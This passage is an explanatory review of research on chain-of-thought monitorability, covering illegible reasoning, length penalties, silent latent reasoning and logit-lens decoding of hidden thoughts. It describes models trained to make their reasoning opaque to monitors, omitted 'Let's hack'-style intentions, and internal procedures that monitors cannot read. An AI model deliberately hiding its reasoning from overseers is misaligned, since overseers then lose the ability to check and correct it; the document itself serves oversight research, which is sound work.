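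It isn't clear that illegible text helps the model. When Jose made models rely on only the legible parts of their chains of thought, accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that they were using the illegible parts. But across repeated attempts at the same questions, he found no correlation between legibility and accuracy. OpenAI's o3 has written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that this can't be an efficient shorthand, since an efficient writer wouldn't repeat a word. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human writing.

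If drift explains the odd language, developers may be able to prevent it with little loss of performance, because the model gains nothing from it. But keeping the chain readable will reduce performance somewhat if the language is a useful code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggested in a January 2026 brief that developers might sometimes turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

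### Longer chains are usually easier to monitor

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. They tested four OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several settings of reasoning effort, which control how long a model reasons before it answers. Monitorability was generally quite low when the chains of reasoning were short. This is fairly good evidence that length itself matters, because the model and the questions stayed the same when the effort setting changed.

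Guan and colleagues found the same link when they followed early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max through reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose at first, then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes largely tracked how many tokens the models used for reasoning. On two sets of questions with planted hints, o3 became harder to monitor as training went on, probably because it was reasoning less.

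In a further experiment, researchers rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. The model did this mostly by writing much less, which was evidently the easiest way to become opaque. Monitorability kept falling after the length had settled, and some chains shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel".

A developer can often replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model at high effort, which performs almost as well and is much easier to monitor. However, this raises the computing bill, which shortening the chain was meant to avoid.

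### Training that made chains easier to monitor

Reinforcement learning can also improve monitorability when monitorability isn't part of the reward. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) on different kinds of problem for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in the question and checked whether a monitor could detect its use. The table gives the average gain in g-mean², the score from 0 to 1 that Guan and colleagues use.

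| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column shows the best score in the period, which slightly overstates the gains. Even so, the benefit clearly came early and depended on the data. Instruction-following problems, which require a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most. When Xiong and colleagues added them at the end, the larger model's peak score still rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57. Training on science alone made the larger model significantly harder to monitor on coding questions and on tests of whether it was hiding its abilities.

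The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model that rarely finds the right answer gets too little reward to develop consistent reasoning habits.

Xiong and colleagues' result on length seems to contradict that of Guan and colleagues. They trained the smaller model on maths with three limits on response length. Its score averaged 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. On coding questions, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.30 as the limit rose. They think that a generous limit encourages rambling, repetitive chains.

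Feron and his co-author found an effect in the same direction when they explicitly penalised long reasoning. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths and then gave them multiple-choice questions with hints. They called a chain of reasoning faithful if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. The more training had shortened a model's reasoning on a separate set of maths problems, the more often its chains were faithful. Part of the increase could be because short answers were more faithful to begin with, but this left about 59 percent of it unexplained in the most heavily penalised model. The penalised models were also more likely to report using the hint when asked afterwards.

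An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had reported that length penalties reduce faithfulness. It measured faithfulness by searching the chains for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor". A chain passes that test if the model writes that the professor favours one answer but it must think for itself, even if it then follows the professor. Feron and his co-author applied their stricter test to the earlier paper's models and found that faithfulness rose as the penalty grew. When they counted mentions instead, they reproduced the earlier result. The direction of the effect depended on the test, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

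These findings conflict less with those of Guan and colleagues than they seem to. Guan's group varied how long a finished model reasons, while the two smaller studies varied how a model learned to reason. The studies also tested different behavior. A model can admit to following a hint in one sentence, which fits in a short chain. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, the chains that left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it. A plan to sabotage a codebase over many steps needs more room, and neither of the smaller studies tested one.

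There is also some doubt about what improved in Xiong's models. As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the question and less to their reasoning when answering. Since the hints were in the question, a model could score well by attending to the question even if its answer depended little on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They ran a second test, altering the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed to match. The results of the two tests agreed well for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one.

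Developers can also train models directly for monitorability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports methods that made monitors significantly more accurate without teaching the model to obscure its reasoning.

### Reasoning in an invented vocabulary

The most extreme way to keep reasoning on the page is to write it in tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 new tokens to existing models and let them write at most 128 of these before answering. A chain looks something like "C AE F A BB D". The tokens mean nothing at the start, so training has to give them a use:

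1. The model reads a question, a written solution and a random string of the new tokens, and learns to give the answer. It can't look back at the written solution while answering, so anything it takes from the solution has to pass through the new tokens.
2. The model then writes its own strings from the question alone, and trains on those strings together with the correct answers.
3. The researchers repeat these two stages three times, with the model's own strings replacing the random ones.
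4. Reinforcement learning then rewards strings that lead to good answers.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 90.8 percent on a set of 500 maths problems when it reasoned in the invented vocabulary, using an average of 144 tokens. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6 percent with an average of 1,671 tokens, 11.6 times as many. The invented vocabulary did slightly better than words on a test of general instructions and on a test of questions that combine several facts.

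On competition mathematics, the model scored 24.4 percent, compared with 25.6 percent with its reasoning written out, but it used an average of 3,438 tokens. If the limit of 128 invented tokens applied there too, more than 3,300 of those tokens, on average, were ordinary text in the answer. The model apparently still did most of its working on the hardest problems in words, as one would expect from the argument from necessity.

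The invented tokens seem to matter to the answer. Shuffling their order cut the score on the 500 maths problems by 7.8 points, and stopping after 32 tokens cut it by 6. Models reasoning in words lost 11 and 11.8 points in the equivalent tests. The model also came to use a few tokens very often and most rarely, as in human languages. This pattern is weak evidence that the tokens carry meaning, because many processes produce it.

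Ramji and colleagues suggest that the tokens could give monitors something new to examine, since an overseer can at least record and count them. But nobody knows what each token means, and knowing might not be enough to follow the reasoning. In training, information from the written solution reached the answer through the hidden states at the positions of the new tokens, and a hidden state can hold far more information than the choice of one symbol out of 64. The tokens may therefore label that information without spelling it out.

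*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces only the first steps of a solution with learned symbols and leaves the rest as text. The symbols come from a type of network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it, so there is a way to translate them back into the original steps, at least for the training examples. Ramji and colleagues deliberately don't require their tokens to encode the written solution, so that the model can find other ways of reasoning. The reasoning may then be restructured as well as condensed, in which case translating it back into the familiar steps would be misleading.

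### Text the answer can spare and a monitor can't

An overseer loses no information when a token always stands for the same stock phrase, because a lookup table recovers the phrase exactly. Asking a model for brief notes is riskier because the model determines what gets left out, but the developer can ask the same question again without requesting brevity.

Methods that judge text by its contribution to the answer are more dangerous. They can delete up to half of a chain without hurting accuracy, but a remark such as "Let's hack" may contribute nothing to the answer and still be the only sentence a monitor needs. Guan and colleagues expect that, in principle, a length penalty will teach a model to leave out whatever it doesn't need for its final answer. That would probably include its reasons for acting.

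Hesitation can be informative. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty made models write "wait" less often on maths problems. But among hinted chains of the same length, those with more of this hesitation were more often faithful. Feron and his co-author speculate that a model may go back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it resolves the conflict by mentioning the hint. A compressor built to preserve accuracy would remove most of this hesitation as unnecessary.

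A penalty can change a model's method as well as its wording. Feron and his co-author asked a model to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84 percent of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs without checking each word and found no mistakes. Some of the drop may be chance, since each model made only about a hundred attempts. The shortcut was visible in the chain, and the model went back to checking each word when prompted to work step by step.

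## What a model computes once the written steps are gone

In the spelling experiment, the shortcut was visible because the model still wrote out its steps. Once training has removed the steps, researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it still performs them internally or has switched to another procedure. They have mostly done this with very small models that solve arithmetic and logic puzzles. These models usually learned a new procedure that reuses some quantities from the old one. When they did perform the written steps internally, it was mainly on short problems.

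### A two-layer network that multiplies

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal computation of a model that multiplies two four-digit numbers. The model has only two layers, each with four attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The researchers trained it from scratch with Stepwise Internalization, which gradually removes the written steps. After 13 passes through the data, it got all the test problems right. A model of the same size trained only on questions and answers got less than 1 percent right, and a 12-layer model trained the same way did no better. These models learned the outer digits of the product but never the middle ones, which depend on the most pairs of input digits.

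In 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the third digit from the right is a 6. Three pairs of digits contribute to that column: 2 × 8 = 16, 3 × 7 = 21 and 4 × 6 = 24. They add up to 61, and the column to the right carries over 5, which makes 66. The digit is therefore 6, with another 6 to carry. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, the total for column k is

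tₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

Dividing tₖ by 10 gives the digit as the remainder and the next carry as the quotient, so the network needs only tₖ at each position.

The network gets there in two stages. In the first layer, each head looks at one digit from each number and stores the pair in the hidden state at the current position. In the second layer, when the model is about to write an answer digit, the heads go back to the positions that hold the pairs for that column. Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree. For the third digit of the example, the stored pairs are:

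| Position where the first layer stores the pair | Pair | Product | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 in 5678 | 2 and 8 | 16 | This column |
| The 6 in 5678 | 3 and 7 | 21 | This column |
| The 6 in 5678 | 4 and 6 | 24 | This column |
| The first answer digit | 3 and 8 | 24 | The carry |
| The first answer digit | 4 and 7 | 28 | The carry |

An attention head stores a weighted mix of the two digits' vectors, not their product. Later parts of the network can compute the product because the mix identifies the pair of digits.

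Two tests support this account. When the researchers swapped one input digit for another in the successful model, the change affected the answer digits it should. In the failed model, changing some of the earlier input digits had no effect on the middle answer digits. A probe could also read the column total, 66 in the example, much more accurately from the successful model's second layer than from the failed model's.

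A probe can find a number that the network never uses, so a further experiment gives stronger evidence than the probe alone. Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer model with no written steps, but added a loss that rewarded it for making the column totals readable in two of its heads. It reached 99 percent accuracy, so the column totals were evidently what the failed models lacked. The new model formed a similar tree, though one of its heads also attended to all the relevant digits at once.

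The successful model encodes the digits themselves as waves. It represents a digit n largely by six numbers:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

The first pair of waves repeats every ten digits, the second repeats every five, and the last term separates even digits from odd. The code suits column arithmetic because a wave that repeats every ten works like a clock face with ten hours. Seven hours after 6 is 3, the digit that 6 + 7 leaves in its column. These six numbers account for nearly all the variation in the model's final hidden states, and the failed model had no obvious pattern of this kind. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that found large language models using a similar code to add.

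### Columns in place of rows

The written solutions that the model learned from go row by row. For 1234 × 5678 they give 1234 × 8 = 9,872, then 1234 × 70 = 86,380 and the running total 96,252, and so on down to the last row. The internalized procedure goes column by column. It keeps the digit pairs and the carries, which any version of long multiplication needs. But the row products and their running totals play no part in the mechanism that Bai and colleagues describe, and its central quantity, 66, appears nowhere in the written solution. (They call the column total a "running sum", but it isn't the running total that the model used to write.)

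This is mostly restructured reasoning. Bai and colleagues didn't probe for 9,872, so some trace of it may remain. Still, a monitor built to detect the numbers from the old written steps would have had the wrong target.

The new procedure may also reflect the network's design as much as the task. Bai and colleagues think ordinary training fails because multiplication makes a network combine digits that are far apart. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. If the products of the digit pairs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Wei trained a 321-parameter network, which repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours, on numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. Transformers given the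 same grid failed on numbers longer than those they had trained on. So the same written method could turn into different internal procedures in different architectures.

### Counters in shallow networks

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give internalization a precise definition. Let h be the original network, P(h) the slow system that runs it over and over, and h′ the same network with new weights. Then h′ internalizes P(h) if

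h′(x) = P(h)(x) for every input x

and h′ always takes less time. The formula compares only the answers. A network could satisfy it with intermediate values that have nothing in common with the old ones.

Their main test is a counter that wraps around like a clock. It adds one input at a time and keeps only the remainder after division by n. If n = 7 and the counter starts at 0, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 take it to 3, then 1 (because 8 − 7 = 1), then 0. The written steps are the intermediate values, and the model has to give the final value after 15, 20 or 25 inputs.

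Models succeeded when they wrote every value but failed when they trained only on the final one. Internalization was less reliable than writing every value. Each run either worked almost perfectly or did no better than guessing, and in one comparison of three counters, about a third of the runs worked. The successful runs needed very few layers. Four were often enough for 25 inputs, and even single-layer networks succeeded on the simplest counters. Four-layer networks also learned to track shuffles of three objects, where, unlike in addition, the order of the steps matters.

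This is hard to reconcile with a silent replay of the steps, which would need about one layer per step. A network that worked this way should also benefit from extra depth, but at an equal number of parameters, extra width helped more. Networks with 25 layers, enough for one per step, did poorly. The shallow networks must be combining many inputs in parallel. This is easy for a counter, because a network can add up all the inputs and take the remainder once.

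Networks internalized counters with a prime n less reliably, succeeding less often with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16, although the written steps are equally easy to learn for all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this is because a network can split some counters into smaller ones. A counter that wraps at 12 is equivalent to one that wraps at 3 and one that wraps at 4 running in parallel, since the two remainders together identify the number. A counter that wraps at 11 can't be split this way. They proved that a transformer can represent the counters that split with a much narrower network than earlier results required, but they did not prove that trained networks use the split. If trained networks do use it, how well a task internalizes depends on the shortcuts its mathematics allows, and the written steps are little help in predicting which tasks will internalize well.

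### Worse answers on unfamiliar inputs

The shortcuts can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained their models on inputs drawn evenly from all possible values, then tested them on sequences with more large numbers. Models that wrote their steps did about as well as before. Internalized models were far less likely to pass, and in the two runs that the researchers followed through training, accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell as they removed more steps. Accuracy on familiar sequences did not predict these failures.

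They attribute this to the different sums the two kinds of model have to learn. With n = 7, a model that writes its steps only adds two numbers of at most 6, and every such pair appears in training. A network that adds all 25 inputs at once gets totals of around 75 in training but around 120 in the skewed test, so it has to find remainders for totals that almost never appeared in training. Adding layers helped with the simplest counter but not reliably with the others.

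These networks haven't internalized the procedure by the strict definition, because they don't match it on every input. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a looser definition that requires only similar average error on one distribution of inputs, and most of their successful runs meet only that one. A developer who tests an internalized model on the kind of problem it trained on could easily conclude that it still matches the full procedure.

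### Two proofs about the same puzzle

Proofs are possible for an even simpler task, called parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. The model has to discover which positions these are. The written steps update the answer one hidden position at a time. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7 and the input is 0100101, the steps are 1, 0, 1. Learning parity from answers alone is computationally hard.

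Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to write these steps and then, as training removes them one by one, learns to do without them. The number of training updates and examples it needs grows only moderately with the length of the input. At each stage, the position that produces the answer starts reading one more of the hidden digits. By the end it reads all of them, adds them up in one go and checks whether the sum is odd:

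answer = parity(x₂ + x₅ + x₇)

This calculation no longer produces the intermediate values 1 and 0. The weights that produced the later written steps remain unchanged, but the direct answer doesn't depend on them. Someone who inspected the weights could find the old procedure intact and wrongly conclude that the model still used it.

This network is correct on every input, unlike the networks that learned counters. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a simplification in the proof, which builds in the odd-or-even check that real networks have to learn.

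*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly the opposite about what happens inside the network. The written solution combines the hidden digits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Eight hidden digits take seven written steps, arranged in three levels. As training removes the written levels one at a time, the network learns to compute each in a separate layer. Its hidden states still contain all seven intermediate values after the written steps are gone, which makes this a nearly pure case of covert reasoning.

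The two proofs are compatible because their training set-ups differ. Huang and colleagues use one layer for each level of the written solution, keep blank positions where the steps used to be, and let each position read only the levels below. This leaves a place for every old step, whereas the single layer in the other proof has no room for a sequence of steps. The comparison suggests that developers have some control over whether internalized reasoning keeps the form of the written steps, at least on a task this simple.

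### One model that answers directly or writes its steps

Tsilivis and colleagues also found that gradual removal may be unnecessary. They trained a model on a random mixture of solutions with all, a few or none of the steps, and put a token in each prompt that gave the length of the answer. That token determined whether the trained model answered directly or wrote out the full solution. When it wrote the full solution, it did better on unfamiliar inputs than the models trained with gradual removal.

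An overseer could ask the model to write out its steps whenever an answer matters, but those steps may not describe what it does when it answers directly. When tracking a counter, for example, the model could find the remainder of one large sum if it answers directly, but count step by step if it writes. The written answer is still useful as a check. If it differs from the direct answer, the overseer has good reason to distrust the direct one.

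### How many silent steps survive

Models that produce silent thoughts before answering have more room to keep the old steps than models that answer at once. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tests this with CODI, which trains one model both to write its steps and to replace them with six silent thoughts. The model starts with the first input, then repeatedly multiplies its result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the correct results are 6, 5 (from 55) and 21.

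On problems this short, the model computes the intermediate value. A probe could read the 5 from all six silent thoughts almost perfectly. To find out whether the model used it, Liang and Pan took two problems with the same last input but different intermediate values and copied a hidden state from one into the other. When they did this just before the first thought, the model gave the other problem's answer 90 percent of the time. At the fifth thought, it did so only 0.5 percent of the time. A probe can therefore read a value at a point where changing it no longer affects the answer. The last input, 4, bypassed the thoughts and went directly to the position that produces the answer.

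With one more multiplication, both intermediate values usually appeared. With four or more multiplications, only the last one or two intermediate values appeared, even with up to 20 silent thoughts. When the researchers divided by a prime instead of 50, those values disappeared too and accuracy collapsed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three-layer models on sequences of up to 32 numbers.

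| Divisor | Written steps | CODI | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 48 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the earlier steps the model can ignore in each task. Multiplying by 25 and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, depending only on whether the previous value was even or odd, so nothing else about the earlier steps matters. With a divisor of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers give the same remainder for different values, so a model can often do well by tracking only the end of the sequence. With a prime divisor, no multiplier does this, and the result depends on every earlier step. CODI also did poorly with 49, which isn't prime, but only 6 of its 48 possible multipliers merge values. The same pattern appeared in a task without arithmetic, in which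 the model followed a sequence of arbitrary lookup tables.

Training a model to write its steps seems to lead it to compute them silently too. When Liang and Pan removed the part of the loss that compares hidden states just before the answer, the late intermediate values remained. When they also stopped training the model to write its steps, those values disappeared. However, silent steps can evidently appear without this training, since a three-layer model trained only on final answers held every intermediate value of a five-step problem. A five-layer model trained the same way held almost none, which suggests that a small change in the network's design can remove them.

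The difference between short and long problems matters most to an overseer, because if a model's internal record contains only the last stages of a long calculation, a better decoder won't recover the earlier stages from it.

### Claims of parallel search

If Hao and colleagues are right that a silent thought can explore several paths at once, Coconut's procedure is restructured in a way that gives it a real advantage, because a model reasoning in writing has to choose one word at a time. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) supports this with measurements from a small trained model that searches a network of linked points. The model's thoughts resembled the points it could reach by that stage of the search more than distant ones, and the most recently reached points most of all.

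In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for parallel search in three kinds of model and found it in one. They first tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training, feeding it a blend of its most likely next tokens instead of a single token. Within a few layers, the model was processing the blend almost exactly as it would have processed the most likely token alone.

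They then used Coconut to train language models that had already learned from ordinary text on ProsQA, the logic puzzles about made-up categories. Removing the silent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer dominated the hidden states from the first thought onward. In models that wrote their steps, the correct next category came first and the final answer came only at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the Coconut models found the answer in a single pass and then copied it through the thoughts. This explains why Dilgren and Wiegreffe found no advantage for silent thoughts on these puzzles.

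In small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, by contrast, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next category and some to the wrong alternatives. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. The pattern also appeared in models that had first learned to write their steps, so training on written steps doesn't rule out parallel search. Width again helped more than depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model scored 96 percent, while a narrow 12-layer model scored 72 percent.

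The researchers suspect that ordinary language training prevents parallel search, because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. In another model, they found that blends of tokens collapsed to a single token in the last layers, and that this tendency grew gradually during training.

Silent thoughts seem to matter little in some larger models too. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and swapped their reasoning between unrelated multiple-choice questions. After the swap, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B stayed at 61 percent with Coconut's silent thoughts but fell from 63 to 43 percent with written steps. Zhang and colleagues call the silent thoughts placeholders. The comparison is slightly biased against silent thoughts, because a wrong written argument can mislead a model that could have answered without one.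 The two methods also scored about the same before the swap, so Llama may not have needed much reasoning to answer these questions.

### From small models to large ones

Small synthetic tasks are useful because researchers know every correct intermediate value. They can check whether each one is present in the model, change it and see whether the answer changes. The experiments above show that a model can give the same answers as before by a different procedure, and that a readable value may have no effect on the answer. Overseers of large models have to take both possibilities seriously.

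The experiments don't show how often either happens in large models. The argument from depth doesn't carry over directly, because a four-layer network can't replay 25 steps one after another, but a model with several dozen layers might have room to replay a short chain. Many of the tasks also have unusually convenient shortcuts. A network can add the inputs to a counter in any order, but it probably can't work out a plan to sabotage a codebase that way. But the results with prime divisors suggest that small models fail to internalize a task at all when it has no shortcut, so a model might need its written steps for such a plan.

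Large models also start from long training on text, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this can change the result. They didn't test models that had fully internalized their steps and had no silent thoughts left to remove. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in large language models, suggests that a single verdict is unlikely. It describes a mixture of step-by-step computation, parallel shortcuts and occasional explanations that a model makes up after it has reached its answer.

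## Translating internal reasoning back into words

If a model internally follows the same steps it used to write out, researchers may be able to translate its hidden states back into those steps. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which reuses the part of the model that normally chooses the next word. Newer tools are language models trained to describe a hidden state in sentences. These descriptions can express much more than the lens can, but they also contain made-up details.

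### The logit lens on a word problem

Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spent on them. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave this problem to a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, which produces six silent thoughts before it answers. They read each thought in three steps:

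1. They took the hidden state from the final layer, which Coconut feeds back into the model as the thought.
2. They multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score.
3. They ranked the tokens by score and kept the top ten.

The table lists the numbers from the written solution that appeared among the top three tokens.

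| Position | Numbers from the written solution |
|---|---|
| First thought | 3 and 10 |
| Second thought | 30 |
| Third thought | None |
| Fourth thought | 5 and 8 |
| Fifth thought | 40 |
| Sixth thought | 30 |
| Output after the sixth thought | 70 |

Someone who already knows the solution can easily follow the sequence. But the lens rarely shows plus or times signs, so a reader who sees 3, 10 and 30 has to guess that the model multiplied. It also shows only single tokens, which makes decimals, percentages and long numbers hard to find. It doesn't show anything the model represents in a form that doesn't correspond to a word.

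### Whether the thoughts affect the answer

Translating a thought into words does little to explain an answer that doesn't depend on that thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore cut the silent reasoning short after zero to five thoughts and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. They did the same with models that write their steps. The table gives the average percentage of thoughts or written steps a model needed before its answer stopped changing.

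| Model and task | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99 | 69 | 54 |
| Llama (1 billion parameters), arithmetic | 91 | 23 | 38 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA logic puzzles | 98 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, ProsQA logic puzzles | 75 | 0 | 1 |

On the logic puzzles, the models' answers were nearly always fixed before the first internal reasoning step. A second set of puzzles gave the same result.

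The thoughts could still have helped without changing the answer's timing. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, it fell by 25 to 32 points in three of the four models, but by only 5.8 points in Llama with Coconut. They used only arithmetic problems for the rest of the study.

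### Searching for a known solution

Reading the lens by eye is slow and prone to wishful interpretation, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated it. Their program starts with the last step of a correct written solution and works backwards. The answer has to be among the top ten tokens at the position where the model answers, and the numbers that produce it have to appear at earlier positions. The program then repeats the search for the numbers that produce those. Each problem had one to ten correct solutions to look for.

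In GPT-2 with Coconut, the program found the original solution in 54 percent of the problems the model answered correctly, and at least one correct solution in 65 percent. That figure rose to 93 percent when the program could use numbers from the question that didn't appear in a thought. Under that rule, the other three models scored between 65 and 71 percent. Without it they scored only 8 to 17 percent, because their thoughts generally contained the results of steps but not their inputs.

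Any search through ten tokens at every position will find some solutions by chance. To estimate how many, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2 to 8 percent of the time. This rules out the possibility that the lens would show any solution one searched for, but the test is fairly easy to pass, since a solution to another problem usually has different numbers throughout. Searching for wrong solutions built from the numbers in the same question would have been a harder test.

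In 24 to 36 percent of the problems the models got wrong, a correct solution was still present, but the model represented a wrong one more strongly. In one problem, Bailey receives an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she had at the start. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The model's second thought gave 40, but its answer was 140, with 60 ranked sixth. It had apparently added the allowance instead of subtracting it. An overseer with the lens could see where the reasoning went wrong even though the model had written only "140".

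Longer solutions were much harder to recover. For GPT-2 with Coconut, recovery succeeded on 99 percent of correctly answered problems with two-step solutions, but on only 38 percent of those with five-step solutions. With CODI, the rate fell from 85 to 20 percent. This fits the finding by Liang and Pan that CODI models keep only the last stages of a long calculation.

Some of the failures came from the search rather than the model. In another problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The written solution adds Monic's 36 crabs to Bo's 40 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46 to get 122. The model never represented 76. It seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 in one step, a valid method that wasn't on the search's list. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore consider their success rates lower bounds.

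### Extracting a solution nobody supplied

An overseer usually has no correct solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method for this situation and tested it on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each took up a single token. It works as follows:

1. The program treats the highest-ranked number in each thought as the result of a step.
2. It lists every way to reach that result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing numbers from the question, from earlier results or from an earlier thought.
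3. It changes one number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the result changes as the proposed step predicts. It does this three times for each step.
4. It works backwards from the answer to join the confirmed steps into a solution.

In one example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. The top number in the third thought was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10, since the question also contains a 10. Changing the 5 to an 8 would give 14 under the first formula and 20 under the second. The first formula passed all three checks and the second passed one. The second could have passed because that check happened to change the 22, which affects both formulas equally and so doesn't distinguish them.

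The method worked best on GPT-2 with Coconut. It extracted a complete solution for 93 percent of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass at least one of the three checks, 84 percent when it had to pass two, and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The medal example suggests that the 67 percent figure is the safest to rely on, although a sound step can fail a check if the model miscalculates after the edit or switches to another method.

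The rates were much lower for wrong answers, by as much as 62 points in the same model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that models are more likely to miscalculate when they skip a step. If so, the lack of a readable solution would be a reason to distrust an answer.

Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model changed CODI's rates by at most 8 points but lowered Coconut's by up to 49. Llama with Coconut settled on its answers early and lost little accuracy when its thoughts were replaced by averages, so it probably did less of its reasoning in the thoughts. Larger models may also be harder to read, but this explains at least part of the fall more simply. The overseer loses the information in either case, but a better lens would help only if the steps were in the thoughts.

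Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that their evidence is correlational, even where a number in a thought changes correctly when the question does. They also warn that the models may be readable because Coconut and CODI both train on written solutions. The lens might recover much less from a model that learned silent reasoning in some other way.

### Evidence from CODI and from looped models

Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues supplied some of the missing causal evidence in a 2025 post, *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński's team studied a Llama model trained with CODI on three-step arithmetic problems. The lens showed the result of the first step in the third thought and that of the second step in the fifth. The team then intervened on the hidden states and confirmed that the model needed these results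 to answer correctly.

They also found that the silent thoughts added little. They trained one model to answer with or without them, and it scored 41.6 percent with them and 36.7 percent without. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the experiment, the thoughts lowered the score by 2.4 points. CODI's developers had reported a benefit of 24.7 points, but they had compared two separately trained models. A model may come to rely on its silent thoughts partly because it never learned to answer without them.

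Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, have been harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues adapted the lens to the recurrent-depth model built by Geiping's group. They found evidence against step-by-step reasoning and against the idea that each loop refines the previous answer. The lens's output became less meaningful as depth increased.

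This result fits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning, since no part of the looped model's training tied its loops to written steps. But the model may not reason in steps at all, or it may do so in a form that the lens can't translate. Geiping and colleagues had found that the hidden states trace distinct geometric patterns from loop to loop, so the computation is orderly in some way, but finding these patterns doesn't translate the states into words.

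### From single words to whole thoughts

The logit lens applies a translation meant for the final layer, so it is less suited to earlier layers. Anthropic's researchers have developed a replacement called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a network's output changes when a number in its input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives each layer its own translation.

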